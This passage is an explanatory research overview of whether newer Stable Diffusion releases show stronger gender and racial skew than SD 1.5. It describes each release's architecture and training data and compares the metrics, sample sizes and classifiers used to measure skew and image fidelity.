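# Image fidelity and demographic bias in Stable Diffusion: do newer releases such as SDXL show stronger skews than SD 1.5?

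## The Stable Diffusion releases and what changed between them

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, Robin Rombach of Stability AI and Patrick Esser of Runway led the work on the first version, building on their earlier research in the CompVis group at LMU Munich. The developers publish each model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone can download a release and make thousands of pictures. For that reason, researchers who study bias in image generators have often tested Stable Diffusion.

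The pictures got visibly better from 2022 to 2024. In *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), users picked their favourite among images from SDXL, with and without an extra refining stage, and from the older versions 1.5 and 2.1. The two SDXL set-ups took about 85% of the choices. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common belief that a model which draws better is also better in other respects. It reports that, across the same three releases, unsafe images became less common but gender bias grew stronger. If this finding is right, someone who switches to a newer release for sharper pictures also gets a narrower portrayal of who does which job, and is unlikely to notice, because each picture looks fine on its own.

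The question is whether higher fidelity (how realistic and well made an image looks) comes with stronger demographic skew (how far the mix of apparent genders or races in a model's images departs from a stated reference). The answer depends heavily on what counts as bias. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. But they prompted each model for three images of each of 100 random objects and scored biases such as a tree appearing when the prompt asked only for an apple. The test did not measure the gender or race of people, so its results do not contradict Wu and colleagues.

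### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

All the releases are latent diffusion models. Rombach and his co-workers described the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It does the heavy computation on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on the pixels.

In the first of two training stages, the developers train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture and the other restores it. In the early releases, the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 block of 16,384 numbers.

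The second stage trains the denoising network. The developers take the latent z₀ of a training picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t rises. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the level t and the encoded caption c, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² small, where ε_θ is the network's estimate. A network that can estimate the noise at every level can also run the process backwards, from pure noise to a picture.

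Generation goes like this:

1. The text encoder, a network that other researchers trained beforehand on large amounts of text or captioned images, turns the prompt into numbers.
2. A random number generator fills a latent with pure noise. It starts from a whole number, the seed. The same seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same picture again, and a different seed gives a different one.
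3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent and the program removes part of it. This repeats, typically some tens of times. At every step the encoded prompt enters the network through cross-attention, layers in which each part of the image draws on the parts of the text that bear on it. A user setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the prompt steers the result.
4. The image decoder, the restoring half of the autoencoder, turns the finished latent into pixels.

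The prompt "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's gender. The denoising network determines it during the third step, from the starting noise and what it learned about pictures with such captions. Because a single picture can't show a skew, researchers run the same prompt with many seeds and count the results. The decoder probably matters little here. Podell and colleagues note that the denoising stage does most of the composition, while a better autoencoder improves fine local detail. A new autoencoder can therefore raise fidelity with hardly any effect on who appears in the picture.

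### The releases from 2022 to 2024

The table gives the main facts for each release. A U-Net is a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it. A transformer processes the latent as a sequence of small patches. The CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders were trained on image-caption pairs, while T5 was trained on text alone. LAION-5B is an open collection of about five billion image-caption pairs from the web.

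| Release | Denoising network | Text encoders | Native resolution | Disclosed training data and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 (20 October 2022) | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP ViT-L | 512 × 512 | English part of LAION-5B, then high-resolution and high-aesthetic subsets; no adult-content filter |
| SD 2.1 (7 December 2022) | U-Net, 865 million | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 768 × 768 | Aesthetic subset of LAION-5B; adult-content filter, strict at first and looser at the end |
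| SDXL base 1.0 (26 July 2023) | U-Net, 2.6 billion | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | About 1024 × 1024, various shapes | An "internal dataset"; contents and filters not disclosed |
| SD 3 Medium (2024) | Transformer, 2 billion | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | 1024 × 1024 | 1 billion images, from synthetic and filtered public data; 30 million aesthetic and 3 million preference images for fine-tuning |
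| SD 3.5 Large and Medium (2024) | Transformer, 8.1 and 2.5 billion | The same three | About 1 megapixel (Large) | Synthetic and filtered public data (Medium); little further detail |

**SD 1.5** is the last in a series of training runs. The first, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, had 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B at 256 by 256 pixels, then 194,000 at 512 by 512 on a subset of 170 million high-resolution images. The developers started version 1.5 from the weights of version 1.2 and, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, trained it for 595,000 more steps on images with a predicted aesthetic score of at least 5. A program estimates that score from how much people would like a picture, so already in 2022 a filter based on taste helped determine which people appeared in the training data. The developers also blanked the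 caption in 10% of cases, which trains the network to work without a prompt and makes the guidance setting possible. RunwayML published the model from its own account and later took the page down, but copies of the weights still circulate.

**SD 2.0 and 2.1** kept the U-Net the same size but changed much of the rest. Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch with a new text encoder, according to a copy of its release notes on GitLink. The training images came from LAION-5B and had an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. The developers also used a classifier and removed images with an estimated probability of 0.1 or higher of being pornographic, according to a copy of the model card on AlphaNeural.

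Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the strict filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The announcement does not quantify the loss or break it down by gender. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the developers made version 2.1 by training 2.0 for another 55,000 steps under the old threshold and then 155,000 under a threshold of 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removes only images that the classifier is almost certain about. But by then the model had already trained for well over a million steps on the strictly filtered set.

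**SDXL** has a denoising network three times as large as that of earlier releases. Podell and colleagues put most of the growth into attention blocks at the coarser levels of the U-Net, with ten at one level where the older models have one. They kept the text encoder from SD 1.5 and added a second, much larger one, for a combined 817 million parameters. They also trained a new autoencoder and gave the network each training image's original size and crop position. Without the size input, they would have had to discard the 39% of their images that were smaller than 256 pixels on a side, or enlarge them and risk blurry output. The crop position was meant to stop the finished model from cutting off heads. They trained the model at 256 pixels for 600,000 steps, at 512 for 200,000 steps, and then at about 1024 in many different shapes. An optional second model, the refiner, was trained only on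 high-quality images and polishes the result.

The report gives almost no information about the training images beyond a chart of their heights and widths. Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* has no section on training data. Yet Podell and colleagues argue for open models partly on the grounds that closed ones make biases hard to assess. Outsiders can measure the skew in SDXL's output but cannot compare it with the training data. The developers did warn, in a short passage on limitations, that large datasets can introduce social and racial biases and that the model may exacerbate them.

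**SD 3** departs furthest from the original design. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the U-Net with a transformer that has separate weights for text and image and passes information both ways between them. It also simplifies how image and noise are mixed, using a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε, and trains the network to predict the direction along that line. The autoencoder keeps 16 numbers per position instead of four. A third text encoder, T5-XXL, adds 4.7 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the denoising network in SD 3 Medium.

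The training data changed as well. People's captions often name only the main subject, so Esser and colleagues had a vision-language model write new captions and used these half of the time. They removed explicit images, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates. After the main training, they tuned their models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on human preferences between pairs of images. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* lists the released version at 2 billion parameters, the smaller of these two sizes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* model card gives the image counts in the table but not where the images came from.

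**SD 3.5** followed in the same year in two main sizes. The smaller has 2.5 billion parameters and a modified transformer, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* page. The card text at Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 medium* states that the two sizes have different training data distributions and may respond differently to the same prompt. Stability AI's catalogue entry *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024) advertises images "representative of the world", with different skin tones and without extensive prompting. It gives no measurements to support this claim, but it does show that the company had come to treat the variety of people as a selling point. Outsiders have little to check the claim against, since the European Open Source AI Index found no training code for SD 3.5 and a model card mainly about how to run the model.

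All of these models are now dated. The Hugging Face page for one archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several major generations behind. The weights do not change, so a measurement from 2023 or 2024 still holds for the model it tested, but it is no guide to the image generators of 2026.

### Many changes at once

If a researcher finds that SDXL draws fewer female doctors than SD 1.5, the cause could be the larger network, the second text encoder, the undisclosed dataset, the higher resolution or the new conditioning on image size. Comparing the two models cannot show how much each change contributed. Adding more releases does not help much, because size and fidelity both rose from SD 2.1 to SDXL, and the architecture also changed after that. Several explanations would therefore fit a trend in skew over time about equally well.

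Another problem with the claim that fidelity "brings" skew is that both result from the data, the network and the tuning. For example, filtering the training data for attractive images could make pictures look better and also change which people appear in them. Fidelity and skew would then rise together without either causing the other, and a developer could perhaps improve fidelity without increasing skew.

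SD 1.5 and 2.1 have practically the same number of U-Net parameters, so network size cannot account for a difference in skew between them. The text encoder, the data, the resolution and the decision to train from scratch remain possible causes. Fewer things changed between 2.0 and 2.1, which share an architecture and a text encoder. Version 2.1 received some extra training with a looser filter. Comparing these two versions would come close to testing the effect of the filter, but Wu and colleagues, who picked one version from each major update, did not include 2.0.

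Isolating a cause requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as the developers do when they study quality. Esser and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks for 250,000 steps, one on the original captions and one on the half-synthetic mix. Training on the mix raised the score on GenEval, a test of prompt consistency (how fully an image shows what the prompt asked for), from 43.3% to 49.8%. Counting apparent genders in the two networks' output would have isolated the effect of captions on skew in the same way, but the team scored the networks only on GenEval.

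Users can run a few such tests on the released models without training anything. SDXL works with or without its refiner, and SD 3 works with or without its T5 encoder. When Esser and colleagues removed T5, raters liked the look of the images just as well (a 50% win rate against the full model) and found them only slightly less faithful to the prompt (46%). "SD 3" may include T5 in one published study and not in another, so a difference between their results may come from the set-up.

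## How demographic skew is measured and compared between models

To measure gender skew, researchers count the men and women in a model's pictures and use a formula to compare the counts with a reference. They also need enough pictures to rule out chance and a reliable way to decide who looks like a man or a woman. Studies make these choices differently, so two of them can report different figures for the same release.

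### Equal shares, the workforce and the training data

The simplest baseline for measuring skew is an equal share for every group. By this standard, half of the engineers a model depicts and half of the nurses should be women. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), calls this demographic parity. Other studies compare the pictures with the real workforce, usually using US labour statistics. A smaller number compare them with the model's training data to find out whether the model has exaggerated the skew in that data.

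The same pictures can do well against one reference and badly against another. Smith and colleagues cite a result from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*: Stable Diffusion drew about 10% women for "engineer", while the training data had 25%. In the US workforce, women hold 16% of engineering jobs, according to the figures that Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use. The model is therefore 40 points short of an equal share, 15 points short of its training data and only 6 points short of the workforce. (The comparison with the training data is also less simple than it looks, because Seshadri and colleagues found that captions often state a person's gender and test prompts do not, which inflates the apparent amplification.)

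Comparing a model's images with the workforce and with an equal split gives conflicting results for nurses. About 87% of US registered nurses are women, so a model that draws 87% of its nurses as women matches the workforce but misses an equal split by 37 percentage points. If a later release draws half of its nurses as men, it has become fairer by the equal-split standard but less accurate about the workforce.

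Workforce figures are also hard to apply because a prompt rarely matches one job category. Gupta and Brown give three examples. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% female) or a housekeeper (about 89%), so they used a weighted average of 46%. "Scientist" covers physicists (about 20% female) and psychologists (about 75%). "Babysitter" has no category of its own, so they used the one for childcare workers. The figures are also for the United States in 2023, while the prompts do not mention a country.

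Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that "amplification" presupposes a baseline, and that comparing a model's output with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or merely copied it. Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap" measures how far a model's output is from workforce demographics, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

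Most studies also measure how far a model's output is from a target without setting a threshold beyond which the model fails. Smith and colleagues distinguish between the two and found few papers that set a threshold. One exception in their survey, by Naik and Nushi, used a band of 5% around the US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it.

### From shares to scores

Wu and colleagues measure the distance from equal shares by the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

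MAD = (1/N) · Σ |x_i − 1/N|

Here N is the number of groups and x_i is the share of group i. The largest possible MAD is (2/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 0.5 for two genders and 0.278 for the study's six racial groups. Gender and race MADs are therefore on different scales, so 0.25 is half the maximum for gender but close to the maximum for race.

With two genders the formula reduces to the distance between the male share and one half. Gupta and Brown use the same quantity in percentage points:

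stereotype score = |male % − 50|

A stereotype score of 30 equals a MAD of 0.30. Because MAD is calculated directly from the male share, readers can check published tables for errors. For the prompt "person stealing" in SDXL, Wu and colleagues report a MAD of 0.237 and a male share of 91.9%, which should give 0.419. The average they report for that column fits 0.419, so 0.237 looks like a misprint.

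Neither measure records the direction of the skew. The amplification gap does:

amplification gap = female % in the images − female % in the workforce

A negative gap means that the model draws a smaller share of women than the workforce has. When researchers average the gap over occupations, positive and negative values cancel, so the mean can be near zero even when there are large errors in both directions.

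Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, prefer normalized entropy, a measure of how evenly the images spread over the groups:

normalized entropy = −Σ x_i · log₂ x_i / log₂ N

Normalized entropy is 1 for equal shares and 0 when every image shows the same group. Subtracting it from 1 gives the normalized Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, a common measure of the difference between distributions that other benchmarks report. Entropy is much more sensitive than MAD at the extremes. It falls by 0.03 when the male share rises from 50% to 60%, but by 0.47 when the share rises from 90% to 100%. MAD rises by 0.10 in both cases.

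Roos and colleagues count the images that match the stereotype, such as male surgeons and female nurses. For K occupations with the same number of images each:

ρ = (1/K) · Σ s_k

where s_k is the share of images of occupation k that show the stereotyped gender. Someone has to decide beforehand which gender that is. A value of 0.5 can mean balance, and values below 0.5 mean that the model reverses the stereotype more often than it follows it.

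Two hypothetical models, each drawing 100 engineers and 100 nurses, show how much the result depends on the choice. As above, the workforce is 16% female for engineers and 87% female for nurses.

| | Model A | Model B | More skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, male share | 80% | 100% | |
| Nurses, male share | 20% | 60% | |
| Overall male share | 50% | 80% | B |
| Mean stereotype score | 30 | 30 | Equal |
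| Mean MAD | 0.30 | 0.30 | Equal |
| Mean normalized entropy | 0.72 | 0.49 | B |
| Stereotype-matching share | 80% | 70% | A |
| Mean amplification gap | −1.5 points | −31.5 points | B |

Model A follows the stereotype in both jobs and generates as many men as women overall. Model B generates mostly men in both jobs. Their average stereotype scores are both 30, because A scores 30 and 30 while B scores 50 and 10. By the share of stereotype-matching images, A is worse, since B's male nurses don't match the stereotype. A single average may therefore support the claim that a new release is "more stereotyped" but not the claim that it is "more male", or the reverse. It is safest to compare the models' male shares for each occupation.

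To express how much two models differ, Gupta and Brown use Cramér's V. For a table of two models by two genders,

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the total number of images. The chi-square statistic χ² adds up, over the four cells, the squared difference between the actual count and the count one would expect if both models had the same male share, divided by the expected count. V is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when one model draws only men and the other only women. By a common convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. For models A and B, χ² is 39.6 over 400 images and V is 0.31.

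An effect size is useful because with enough images almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Gupta and Brown, using 2,000 images per release, found a statistically significant four-point difference between two releases, but V was 0.05. However, V shrinks when one set of images is much smaller than the other. In a side test, they compared 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with a much larger set from the open models. The male shares differed by 16 points, and they called the resulting V of 0.080 a small effect. If the sets had been the same size, the same difference would have given a V of about 0.19.

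### The ceiling

Once every picture of an occupation shows the same gender, no later release can score worse on it. In Wu and colleagues' test, SD 1.5 already drew every flight attendant and every nurse as a woman, and seven of the ten occupations were within 0.05 of the maximum MAD. Chef, cook and pilot accounted for 85% of the remaining room for the average to rise, so a comparison of later releases with SD 1.5 depends largely on these three jobs. A test limited to occupations that the earlier model already gendered strongly would show little change even if a later model became much more skewed on other occupations.

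Even releases that both score 100% might differ by a few percentage points. If a model draws 50 women in 50 images, its underlying share of men could still be as high as 7%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. A few points matter more near the end of the scale than in the middle, because a model that goes from 5% women to 1% draws women one-fifth as often, though its stereotype score rises by only 4 points.

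### How many images are enough

A model's true male share for a prompt is the share it would reach over an endless run of seeds. A batch of n independent images estimates that share p with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Near an even split, the margin of sampling error is about ±10 percentage points for 100 images and ±14 for 50. It is narrower for lopsided shares, about ±4 points at 95% male with 100 images. Gupta and Brown made 100 images per occupation and release, while Wu and colleagues made 50. Gupta and Brown flag 16 of their 80 male shares as too close to 50% to identify a majority. Both releases in a comparison have sampling error, so near an even split their shares must differ by about 14 points with 100 images each, or 20 points with 50 each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a single occupation.

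The absolute value in the stereotype score biases it upward. A perfectly balanced model will rarely produce exactly 50 men in 100 images, and a miss in either direction counts as skew. On average, such a model scores 4 with 100 images and 5.6 with 50. This bias matters little for firefighters but could matter for near-balanced jobs, and it makes scores from samples of different sizes hard to compare.

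These margins assume that each image is an independent draw, but in practice images share prompts and seeds. Prompt wording alone can have a large effect. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of" someone in four neutral phrasings and had people label about 2,000 results. Women made up 19% of the faces for "an individual", 23% for "one person", 26% for "a human being" and 55% for "a person". Generating more images of "an individual" would make the 19% estimate more precise but would not show how much the result depends on the phrasing.

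Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If the images come in batches of m and any two images in a batch have a correlation r,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Gupta and Brown generated 100 images per occupation, 20 from each of five prompts. Assuming a correlation (r) of 0.1 between images from the same prompt, the 100 images would carry as much information about the occupation in general as 34 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from ±10 to ±17 points. Their index of prompt sensitivity, the standard deviation of the male share across the five prompts, averages about 10 to 13 points depending on the release. Some of that variation is noise, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points with 20 images per prompt and an even gender split.

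Gupta and Brown also reused the same 20 seeds for all models and occupations, so the 2,000 images from each release start from only 20 patterns of noise. Teo and colleagues show that images from the same seed keep features such as pose when the prompt changes slightly, but the gender sometimes flips, so it is unclear how much shared seeds affect gender. Gupta and Brown's tests treat all 2,000 images as independent, so their margin of ±1.8 points for a whole release is probably too narrow. The margin also applies only to the 20 occupations they chose, and for a claim about occupations in general, the relevant sample size is closer to 20 than to 2,000.

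### Who decides what gender a picture shows

Large studies use software to label images. DeepFace is an open-source package for analysing faces, and FairFace is a classifier trained on a set of faces balanced by race. MiVOLO estimates age and gender and can use the body as well as the face. CLIP, the image-text model behind some of Stable Diffusion's text encoders, can also classify a picture by matching it to descriptions such as "a man" or "a woman".

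Researchers test such tools on generated faces by specifying a gender in the prompt and checking whether the tool's label matches it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on front-facing portraits of Asian, Black and White women and men from SD 2.1 and SD 3.5 Medium, cropped to the face. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) reports it on 40,000 images from eight more recent models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a third test, on 1,832 faces cropped from group pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct gender labels. The two portrait columns are for prompts without adjectives such as "happy" or "intelligent".

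| Tool | SD 2.1 portraits, women / men | SD 3.5 Medium portraits, women / men | Images from eight models | Faces from group pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1 / 99.6 | 76.5 / 100 | 81.3 | 92.7 |
| FairFace | 96.8 / 98.9 | 99.8 / 100 | 99.2 | Above 99 |
| InsightFace | 80.9 / 87.5 | 83.0 / 89.8 | 77.5 | Not tested |
| CLIP | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Above 99 |

DeepFace almost never labels a man as a woman, but it labelled nearly half of the SD 2.1 women as men. FairFace correctly labelled 97% of the same women, so they were not unusually ambiguous. DeepFace did worst on Black women, with 32.5% correct for SD 2.1 and 58.5% for SD 3.5 Medium. It also recognised 68.7% of the SD 2.1 women generated from "happy" prompts, but only 11.3% of those from "unhappy" prompts. If a model generates executives and judges with stern faces, DeepFace might report more men in those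 jobs for that reason alone.

DeepFace also misclassifies photographs of real people. Wei and colleagues measured its accuracy at 81.5% on 739 such photographs, practically the same as on synthetic faces. The earlier *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared DeepFace's results with human labels and reported an average F1 score of 0.81 for gender, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false ones.

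Teo and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a result. If a model's true female share is p, and the classifier is right on a fraction a_w of women and a_m of men, then on average

measured female share = p · a_w + (1 − p) · (1 − a_m)

If exactly 50% of the people generated by both SD 2.1 and SD 3.5 Medium were women, DeepFace, with the error rates in the table, would classify 26% as women for SD 2.1 and 38% for SD 3.5 Medium. A researcher would wrongly conclude that both models favour men and that the newer one had improved by 12 points.

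Wei and colleagues argue that comparisons within one pipeline are fairly robust because a stable classifier bias affects both sides alike. The formula partly supports this. With constant error rates, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by (a_w + a_m − 1), so it shrinks but keeps its sign. DeepFace's error rates, however, changed between Stable Diffusion releases. Doh and colleagues also found that SD 3.5 draws women who look younger and closer to conventional standards of beauty. That may be why DeepFace recognises more of them, and it means that a change in style can be mistaken for a change in the gender mix.

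Even accurate classifiers introduce some error. Teo and colleagues tested one with about 97% accuracy on faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. Human labellers classed 64.2% of the faces as women, while the classifier put the share at 61.0%. Solving the formula for p, with error rates from a labelled test set, brought the estimate to 63.8%. The correction is easy to apply, but it works only if those error rates also hold for the images being measured. Rates from cropped portraits may not hold for full scenes of people at work.

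This uncertainty affects Gupta and Brown's results, because they used DeepFace throughout. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. DeepFace had labelled roughly a quarter of all their images as female. If it had missed half of all women, about 12 of the 50 labels should have been wrong, so the worst rates from the portraits can't apply in full. But the sample is small, and if only a dozen of the images showed women, two errors could still mean that DeepFace missed one woman in six. Gupta and Brown also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face.

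A comparison with Wu and colleagues' results gives more reason for doubt. They found that 100% of the images of nurses from SD 2.1 showed women, while Gupta and Brown, using somewhat different prompts, found 59%. A classifier that missed half of the women would produce a similar drop. The prompts may explain part of the gap, and only relabelling the same images could settle the question.

Wu and colleagues classified the images with two programs, FairFace and MiVOLO, which agreed on 91.88% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83. Two annotators reviewed the remaining images, and the majority label was used. This procedure is stronger than using a single classifier, although both programs can agree on the wrong label.

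Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are a newer option. Roos and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA, whether the person was male and kept only images with a clear yes or no. Bochernitsan and colleagues had a vision-language model choose between "male" and "female", and relied on earlier work that found high agreement with human annotators. Neither paper gives separate error rates for women and men, which matter most after the experience with DeepFace.

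Most of these methods need a visible face, and Roos and colleagues discarded pictures without one. The count may therefore miss a surgeon in a mask or a welder behind a visor. If a model's pictures of some job show men with hidden faces more often than women, the measured share of men will be too low.

### Labels for race

Race is harder to label than gender. FairFace and DeepFace agreed on race for only 55.75% of Wu and colleagues' images (kappa 0.41), so people had to settle many more cases than for gender, and the team discarded 6.7% of the images for lack of a majority. With four broad groups (White, Black, Asian and others), FairFace correctly labeled 87.9% of Wei and colleagues' generated images and DeepFace 80.2%. When the tools also had to distinguish Indian and Latino faces, their accuracy fell to 78.9% and 75.8%. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image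 Generation* reports 95–96% accuracy for FairFace and CLIP, but its test left out categories that tools often confuse, such as Middle Eastern and Latino.

People struggle with the same categories. Wei and colleagues showed each of 19 raters 300 generated faces. The raters' labels matched the race in the prompt for 97% of Black, 96% of Asian and 89% of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and split Latino faces almost evenly between Latino and Middle Eastern. A reported shift among Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian faces between two releases is therefore weak evidence, while a change in the share of White, Black or East Asian faces is easier to trust.

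### What two labels leave out

A generated figure has no gender identity. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) notes that classifiers predict perceived gender and that the usual categories do not cover the full range of gender. Wei and colleagues treat the label only as a record of how a model depicts gender, and the results on Stable Diffusion are best read the same way.

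When there are only two gender labels, researchers must label an androgynous figure as a man or a woman, or exclude it. Wu and colleagues discarded 3.5% of their images because their classifiers and annotators could not agree on a gender. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace does not capture non-binary or gender-nonconforming presentations at all. If one release produces many ambiguous figures and the next produces only clearly recognizable men and women, the male share could stay the same even though the range of gender presentation has narrowed.

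## How image fidelity is measured and what newer releases lost in variety

To test whether fidelity and skew rise together, researchers also need to measure fidelity. They can compare a model's images with real photographs or ask people which images look better. For SDXL, the two methods produce opposite results.

### Likeness to real photographs

The most common automatic measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program feeds a set of real photographs and a set of generated images to Inception-v3, a network that recognises objects, and keeps the list of numbers (the features) that the network computes for each image. It treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points with mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculates the distance between the clouds:

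FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The second term penalises a model whose images vary less than the real ones, even if they all look like photographs. FID therefore mixes fidelity with variety, and a bad score alone doesn't show which one is poor.

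Precision and recall measure fidelity and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space where real photographs lie. That region is marked out by spheres around the real images, each large enough to reach the image's k-th nearest real neighbour. For recall, the spheres go around the generated images instead, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside them. A model that repeatedly makes one flawless picture has perfect precision and almost no recall.

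Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) point out in *DIG In* that a model can raise its recall by making mistakes. A few strange generated images far from all others get very large spheres, which may include many real photographs by accident. The paper uses coverage instead, the share of real images whose own sphere contains at least one generated image. A related measure, density, counts how many generated images fall into the spheres around real ones, so a model scores higher when its images are where real photographs are most crowded.

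These scores all depend on the reference photographs and on the network that computes the features. Hall and colleagues note that Inception-v3 responds to texture more than to shape, and that its training set, ImageNet, has few pictures from outside the West. The usual reference is MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. A polished studio portrait may please a viewer and still differ greatly from the photographs in MSCOCO.

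### What people prefer

The alternative is to show people two or more images for the same prompt and ask them to choose. Public leaderboards turn many such votes into ratings. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time.

Preference models such as HPSv2 and PickScore replace human voters by predicting which generated image a person would pick. Their developers trained them on choices people had made between such images. Researchers still use these models, and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports both scores alongside several measures of variety. The extra measures are necessary because a preference model rates one image at a time. If a generator produced the same attractive nurse for every seed, each copy would get the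 same high score.

Votes also measure different things depending on the question. When Podell and colleagues compared SDXL with the commercial generator Midjourney v5.1, they asked raters which image followed the prompt better. SDXL won 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons, but this result is weak evidence about realism. Even when raters just pick a favourite, they may choose a plainer image because it includes everything in the prompt.

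### SDXL wins the votes and loses on FID

In the four-way preference test, SDXL with its refiner received 48.4% of the votes, SDXL alone 36.9%, SD 1.5 7.9% and SD 2.1 6.7%. Podell and colleagues also computed FID on 10,000 MSCOCO image-caption pairs at a range of guidance scales. SDXL had the worst FID of the three releases and only a slightly better score for agreement with the prompt.

The developers concluded that FID is unsuitable for this kind of model and that people should judge the images instead. They had an interest in preferring the measure that favoured their own product, but they also cited earlier work by Kirstain and others, which found that FID on MSCOCO gets worse as images become more attractive. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) notes that SDXL tends to produce stylised, art-like pictures when the prompt gives little detail. Even when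 well made, such pictures are unlike the snapshots in MSCOCO, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

The gap between releases probably comes from what the denoising network generates, not from the image decoder. When Podell and colleagues used each release's autoencoder to compress and restore real photographs, SDXL's results were closest to the originals, with an FID of 4.4, compared with 5.0 for SD 1.x and 4.7 for SD 2.x.

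Whether SDXL improved fidelity depends on the measure. It scores worse than earlier releases on FID, but people preferred its images by a wide margin. A stronger skew in SDXL could therefore be a side effect of higher fidelity only if fidelity is measured by human preference. The votes show no similar improvement from SD 1.5 to SD 2.1, which came last, though both rarely won against SDXL, so the test is a weak guide to how they compare with each other. If skew grew between those two releases, better-looking images are not an obvious reason.

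### Measuring prompt consistency and variety

Research on image generators now usually reports three groups of scores. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), for example, lists FID, precision and density under visual quality; recall, coverage and the Vendi score under variety; and CLIPScore under agreement with the prompt.

CLIPScore uses the CLIP model to turn the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is higher when the image contains what the prompt describes. For a newer measure, the Davidsonian Scene Graph score (DSG), a language model breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that fit the prompt. For "a dog holding a frisbee", the questions might be whether there is a dog, whether there is a frisbee, and whether the dog is holding it.

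To measure variety for one prompt, researchers generate several images and average the similarity of all pairs. The Vendi score also uses similarities between images, but to estimate how many distinct images the set contains. Unlike recall and coverage, neither measure requires reference photographs.

### Four releases, many settings

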